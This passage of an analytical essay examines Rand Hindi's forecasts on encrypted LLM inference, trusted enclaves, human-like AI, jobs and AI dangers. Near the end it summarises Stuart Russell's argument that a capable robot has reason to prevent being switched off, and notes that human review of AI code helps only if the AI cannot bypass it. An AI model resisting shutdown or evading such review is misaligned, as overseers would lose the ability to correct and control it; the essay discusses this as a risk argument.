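| ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | Write one token | 1 GPU | 311 seconds |
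| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | Write one token | 1 GPU | 544 seconds |

The GPUs differ, and the writing times are less reliable than they look. Cachemir's 97 seconds is the time for one layer multiplied by 32. When the ROSETTA team, which shares some members with Cachemir's, rebuilt Cachemir in their own software, it took 490 seconds. ROSETTA's time is also a sum of separately timed parts. Kanpak and Unat ran the complete loop, including the choice of each token, which partly explains why their system is the slowest even though its model is by far the smallest.

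Encryption does little harm to the quality of the answers. With Cachemir's approximations, Llama-3-8B scored 71.6% on a test of recognising paraphrases, compared with 71.3% without them. This supports Hindi's belief that people could have the same service in private if it were faster.

Hindi was closer on cost than the late chips would suggest. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, a token of Llama-3-8B costs about 5 cents with Cachemir and 17 cents with ROSETTA. Those costs are 5 to 17 times his target, but tens of thousands of times less than his earlier figure of $5,000. Most of the drop probably reflects different assumptions rather than progress since 2023. His figure was an upper limit for a larger, or at least unspecified, model, and it assumed a method that refreshes one number at a time on an ordinary processor. CKKS refreshes thousands at once, and moving Cachemir to a GPU made it 158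 times faster.

Speed is a much bigger problem. Hindi's estimate assumed one token per second, and these systems are roughly 100 to 300 times slower on one GPU. A 500-token answer would take between 13 and 43 hours. With eight GPUs, TurboFHE processes a prompt only four times as fast as with one, so each prompt costs twice as much.

Software can still improve quickly. In 2025 the best-known system for running BERT-Base, a small model that analyses text but does not write it, on encrypted data took 602 seconds on one GPU. You et al. ran the same method on the same type of GPU in under 25 seconds. That speedup of more than 24-fold exceeds the 14-fold a year Hindi needed, but it came from replacing a slow early program, which can't be repeated every year. On Llama-3-8B, where Park et al. had already done much of this work, You et al. gained only 36% on a single GPU.

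Larger models will also need far more memory. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-8B, which normally fits on a gaming graphics card, takes up 112 terabytes once prepared for FHE, though they found a way to compress this more than 100-fold.

Hindi's five years end in April 2028. By then a small encrypted model may well cost a cent per token, but a normal encrypted conversation with a model as good as the ones people now pay for looks unlikely.

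### What encryption leaves open

A faster system would still face Eli Ben-Sasson's objection that users cannot tell whether the server ran the right computation. Jayashankar and colleagues accept this limitation, and Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the rules. Providers have a reason to cheat, because encrypted computing is so expensive that secretly using a smaller model could save them a lot of money.

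For blockchains, Hindi's answer is to have many parties repeat the calculation. That is hard to apply here because the other parties would need the model's weights, which most leading AI companies keep secret. It could work for a model that anyone can download, but every check would take as much computing as the original answer. A mathematical proof could keep the weights secret, but it would require even more computing.

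Ian Miers's warning that someone always holds the key matters less for private AI than for Zama's blockchain product, because in THEMIS and AR-HE the user holds it. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) explain in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that some systems reduce the cost per request by packing several users' prompts into one encrypted value. This requires those users to share a key, so people who keep their own can't save money this way.

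Hindi also overstated how certain the mathematics is. He told Bankless that the cryptography was "mathematically proven to be secure" and that even a quantum computer could not break it. The proofs assume that lattice problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. A much better method for solving these problems could break FHE or force its users to adopt larger, slower keys. Weaknesses that people or AI systems find in encryption based on other problems would not necessarily affect FHE.

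### The rival that already works

Trusted hardware can already run a private chat service at normal speed. Biderman, Narayan and Ré tested this in *Mind the Trust Gap*, using an Nvidia GPU and an AMD processor that can both seal off their memory from the machine's operator. The user's device first agrees on a temporary key with the sealed area. It then checks that the chips are genuine and running the expected software before sending the prompt, which only the sealed area can decrypt.

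Inside, the model works on ordinary readable text, so the protection adds little work. The initial check took 2 to 6 seconds. After that, a model with 32 billion parameters, four times as many as Llama-3-8B, handled only 0.3% fewer requests per second than it did without protection. A model with 3 billion parameters handled 22% fewer, because smaller models run faster and encrypting data between the two chips takes up a larger share of the total time.

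The user has to trust Nvidia and AMD, and in this test also had to trust Microsoft, which ran the cloud service and did not publish all of the software involved. The prototype had not undergone a security audit. Companies are selling the approach anyway, and Lim and colleagues name Duality Technologies, NEAR.AI and Tinfoil among those that have adopted it.

Hindi's criticism of enclaves is strongest for blockchains, where a stranger may own the machine and have unlimited time to attack it. A large cloud company also has physical access to its machines, but it has a reputation to lose and customers who can sue. Zama itself uses enclaves as an extra safeguard. Someone who wants to discuss an illness with a capable model today realistically has to choose between an enclave and a provider's promise, and the enclave is clearly better. FHE would remove the need to trust the chipmakers, but users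 would have to want that enough to pay for it and wait for the answer.

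## Human-like AI, jobs and the dangers he sees

Hindi made one of his earliest public forecasts about AI around 2015, in a TEDx talk at the École Polytechnique, near Paris, called *How Artificial Intelligence Will Make Technology Disappear*. Snips was then building a smartphone interface and not yet a voice assistant. In the talk, Hindi complained that devices kept interrupting people, and he did not mention privacy. He said a person had one connected device in 1995 and three in 2005, and would soon have 10 to 15, all sending notifications at once. He expected more than 100 billion connected devices by 2025, and predicted that the interruptions would get worse for a few years before AI made them vanish.

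He had in mind a kind of AI called "context awareness", software that works out what its user is doing. It would learn from emails who matters to the user, and use this to tell which Michael a calendar entry refers to. Location data would reveal habits, such as going to the gym at five. The software would use both to predict what the user wanted, so a phone would stay silent in a meeting and devices would ask for confirmation only when the software was unsure.

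His figure for 2025 was far too high. The market research firm IoT Analytics put the number of connected devices that year at about 21 billion, not counting phones and computers, and adding those would still leave the total well below half of what Hindi expected. He also thought people might own 1,000 devices each by 2035, because growth was exponential. By his figures, ownership tripled in the decade to 2005 and would rise about fivefold over the next 20 years. Reaching 1,000 would then take a 67-fold increase in ten years.

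Technology has not disappeared from people's attention either. By December 2017 Hindi was relying on speech to make it disappear, and The Agility Effect (2017) reported his view that talking to an AI would free people from technology's hold. But using AI agents well still takes a lot of attention. In his 2026 interview with The Big Whale, Hindi said it requires precise instructions, management skills and a sense of how software systems fit together.

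He compared computing to electricity, which was once dangerous and unreliable but now goes unnoticed in people's walls. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that context awareness depends on people's messages and movements, while electricity requires no information about its users. Hindi showed his audience an analysis of location data from 100,000 people in Paris.

### Why he thinks human-like AI is impossible

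In autumn 2018 Hindi spoke at Talent Connect, LinkedIn's conference for recruiters, in Anaheim, California, according to ERE's *More Than Ever, Companies Win or Lose on Their People* (2018). He argued that human intelligence combines logic with emotion, and that people who could not feel would be unable to make everyday decisions. In his view, feeling requires consciousness, which machines will never have. He concluded that nobody can build human-like AI, meaning a machine with both logical and felt emotional intelligence, and that people will keep a monopoly on emotional tasks. He called the total replacement of human beings "science fiction", according to *Will Artificial Intelligence really change the way we work?*, an account of his views by the e-learning company DynDevice.

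The best evidence that people need feelings to decide comes from brain injuries. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list options and their likely consequences. But he felt very little, and he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents. Damasio and his colleagues also had patients with similar injuries play a card game in which two of the four decks paid large prizes but lost money over time. Healthy players learned to avoid those decks, but the patients kept going back to them.

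Damasio thought healthy players were following bodily hunches before they could explain their choices. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004, they found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so the hunches may not have been necessary. Elliot's injury may also have damaged more than his emotions.

Still, Hindi is probably right that emotion helps people decide. It gives some options more weight and brings deliberation to an end. But software can do both without feeling anything. A chess program scores each position and plays the best move it has found when its time runs out. Patients like Elliot show what happens when a human brain loses part of its usual method for deciding, but their cases are weak evidence about machines that use a different method.

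Whether feeling requires consciousness is mostly a matter of definition. If an emotion has to be felt, only something conscious can have one. Hindi's argument therefore depends on his claim that machines will never be conscious, which he does little to support. Some scientists at least partly agree with him. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. But scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness that could justify ruling out conscious machines forever. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the leading scientific theories. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' criteria.

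Even if Hindi is right about consciousness, people might not keep a monopoly on emotional work, because a machine may be able to do it without feeling anything. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question describes a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's idea, and asks for the most effective reaction. The models got 81% of the answers right on average, compared with 56% for people.

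Choosing the right answer in a test is easier than comforting someone over many months, and people also care who is comforting them. In experiments with more than 6,000 participants, published by Matan Rubin and colleagues in 2025, people rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The monopoly Hindi describes may therefore survive where customers want another person to care about them, but it looks much weaker where they want a tactful answer late at night.

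### Could a paradox stop a machine?

Hindi was more open to the possibility that machines might one day do every logical task. At a recruitment event in London in 2019, he described general AI as a system that could undertake "any logical task" and mentioned estimates that it might arrive as early as 2030, according to Recruiter's *Resourcing in the future will mean humans still work with machines* (2019). But he believed people would keep one advantage, the ability to trap such a machine with a paradox. PeopleScout, the recruitment company that hosted the event, lists solving logical paradoxes among the things he thought people would contribute.

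The sentence "this sentence is false" is a paradox of this kind. If it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. A badly written program might run forever trying to resolve it, but programmers routinely prevent this with a time limit. A language model does not have this problem because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It will normally reply that the sentence is a well-known paradox and explain why.

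People do not solve such paradoxes with emotion either. The logician Alfred Tarski dealt with this one in the 1930s by showing how to build formal languages in which no sentence can describe itself as false. Hindi may have been thinking of dilemmas, where the arguments on each side are equally good and a person decides by feeling, but a machine can settle those by choosing at random.

The philosopher John Lucas made a more serious argument of this type in 1961. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas said people could see that the statement was true, so no machine that followed such rules could match them. But people can be sure the statement is true only if they know the rules never lead to a contradiction, which they usually don't know for a complicated system.

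### People and machines as partners

Hindi's interest in jobs is partly personal. According to a summary of his talk *How not to lose your job to AI* (2017), his father lost his work as a trader to a machine, and Hindi realised that he himself was automating such jobs. Earlier that year, he had led a French government working group on the subject with Lionel Janin of France Stratégie, a government think tank. After two months, Hindi, Janin and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle* that AI would transform far more jobs than it eliminated. They relied on an estimate by France's employment advisory council that fewer than 10% of jobs were at risk of disappearing and about half would change substantially.

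The group recommended judging whether a machine could take over a task by asking whether the technology was ready, whether the task called for narrow or general thinking, and whether society would accept the change. It also asked whether the task needed emotional intelligence or complex manual work. Hindi still used these last two tests in London in 2019. He said that 10% of French jobs would vanish, including those of truck drivers, accountants and traders. People would share another 50% with machines, including the jobs of doctors, software developers and call centre staff. The remaining 40%, including those of nurses, managers and designers, would be new or stay as they were.

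In their report, Hindi and colleagues were less confident that partnership would be pleasant. They imagined a call centre in which software answers 80% of calls and staff handle the difficult ones with an AI that looks things up. In another version, the AI listens to every call and writes replies for the employee to read aloud. The employee still does the emotional part of the job but has no say in anything. Laurence Devillers and other researchers wrote in an annex that even nursing and psychotherapy could change significantly, whereas in London Hindi simply called jobs that need a lot of emotional intelligence "safe".

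The group also assumed that a person with an AI does much better than an AI alone. Its example was a 2016 cancer-detection contest in which the AI made errors in 7.5% of cases, people in 3.5%, and people with AI in 0.5%. But in 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, the case for keeping a person involved gets weaker as AI improves.

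Many analysts still hold a view close to Hindi's. In June 2026 the Institut Jacques Delors (2026) expected more than half of jobs in rich countries to change profoundly and people to move towards critical thinking, emotional intelligence and supervision.

### What he does as an employer

Hindi told The Big Whale that his company, Zama, has stopped hiring until every team has built AI into its daily work, and that a manager who wants more engineers must first show what the team has automated. He makes exceptions for cybersecurity and sales. He says AI will never close a large contract or build a partnership, because these depend on human relationships. This applies his 2018 argument about emotional work to sales, and it has the same weakness. Buyers may well prefer to deal with a person, but that preference could change if they start using AI agents to choose suppliers.

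He is more pessimistic about beginners. He said an experienced employee with "an army of agents" now does what an army of juniors used to do, so he thinks hiring a senior person, even at a much higher salary, is clearly better than training someone. Zama's teams had stopped taking interns three years earlier, though he said this was because interns left after six months. In 2017, by contrast, his group's main remedy was training. They wanted workers to spend more of their careers learning and companies to do much of the teaching.

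A company can save money by letting others train juniors, but if most employers follow Hindi's example, they will eventually run short of the seniors with ten years of experience he wants to hire.

Hindi predicts that juniors will become founders instead. He expects a difficult period in which graduates cannot find work, followed by a wave of start-ups from 20-year-olds who grew up with AI, and millions of tiny technology firms with annual sales of a few hundred thousand euros each. Cheap AI makes it easier to start a company, but founders also need customers, savings and knowledge of an industry, which people often get from the kind of job he expects to disappear. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2020 that the founders of America's fastest-growing new companies were 45 on average when they started. Hindi accepts that founders used to be older and says this is changing, but gives no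 figures. He founded a company as a teenager and now invests in start-ups, so he may overestimate how many graduates could become founders.

He also said that AI widens the gap between workers, because an exceptional engineer can now do the work of fifteen people while an average one stays average. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the opposite among more than 5,000 customer support workers. An AI that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Beginners gained the most, and the best workers hardly gained. Both claims may be correct, because software that suggests replies passes on the habits of good workers, whereas someone directing agents has to know what good work looks like.

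If Hindi is right that one engineer can do the work of fifteen people, his old distinction between jobs that change and jobs that vanish becomes less reassuring. That engineer's job has been "transformed" rather than lost, but the company needs the other fourteen people only if it finds fifteen times as much work to do.

### Are young people losing jobs?

American payroll data partly support Hindi's prediction about juniors. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The drop was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, and it remained after the researchers controlled for company-wide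 shocks.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. The study combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

Both results can be true, because an average over workers of all ages can hide a fall among the youngest, and a company can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. The American result could have other causes, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose in 2022. Both studies mostly predate the agents Hindi was talking about. They make his view of juniors plausible, at least in the United States, but they do not show that AI has closed off most first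 jobs. Neither tests whether the people affected go on to found companies.

Hindi admitted that companies had not yet measured a real return on their spending on agents, but said he was convinced that they would have an answer within a year (by May 2027) and that it would be positive.

### The dangers he talks about

Most of the dangers Hindi names are ones a company or a customer would notice. He has worried longest about personal data gathered in one place, although he now blames companies' business models less. In December 2025 he told Bankless that data is "toxic for a company" because it creates liability, and that AI founders would happily do without it if they could. In 2015 he also worried about intrusive devices and warned of "technological slavery" if AI did not tame them.

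His recent worries concern agents. He told The Big Whale that models change so quickly that the same request may give a different result tomorrow, and that a model might introduce a bug or paste a credit card number into a program. So at Zama, a person must review all code and press the deploy button before it reaches customers. He is happy for staff without technical training to write code on that condition. He called human review non-negotiable until companies have a stable way of checking AI-written code, but said Zama would not necessarily keep the rule forever.

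The rule is sensible, but it conflicts with his hopes for productivity. A person who produces as much code as fifteen engineers has to review all that code, and may end up approving most of it unread. Hindi and colleagues warned in 2017 that people who delegate more and more to AI may stop feeling responsible for the result.

He also expects attackers to use AI, and compares the situation to the early 1990s, when computer viruses were new. He is fairly optimistic about defence, since AI lets a small security team watch 50 services at once and could give a start-up the same protection as a major bank. But attackers need to find only one weakness, and many small firms will not have the skilled engineer his plan requires.

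### What he has not said about advanced AI

In these talks and interviews, Hindi does not say whether he thinks advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. In his TEDx talk, he mentioned the idea only to say that he was not talking about "the robot kind that will kill us all". He also does not discuss alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, or say how governments should regulate the most capable models.

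The 2017 report comes closest to these subjects, but a group wrote it. It describes AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence as science fiction for the time being. It also recommends that people always be able to take back control from a machine, but in a passage about workers whose software tells them what to do. Its legal subgroup saw no urgent need for new laws and wanted to let the technology mature first. This advice concerned the narrow systems of 2017, and it would be unfair to treat it as Hindi's opinion of today's systems.

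His argument that human-like AI is impossible would not settle these questions even if every premise were true. People who fear losing control of AI worry about its abilities and goals, neither of which depends on feelings. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to prevent that, even without fearing death. A machine without feelings would also have no compassion to restrain it. Hindi accepts that machines may one day do every logical task, which would include planning, writing software and finding flaws in other people's software. He already expects attackers to use AI in this way.

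Zama's deploy button is more relevant to these concerns than anything Hindi has said about consciousness, because it lets a person stop an AI's work before it does harm. It would help only as long as that person could understand the code and the AI could not bypass the button.
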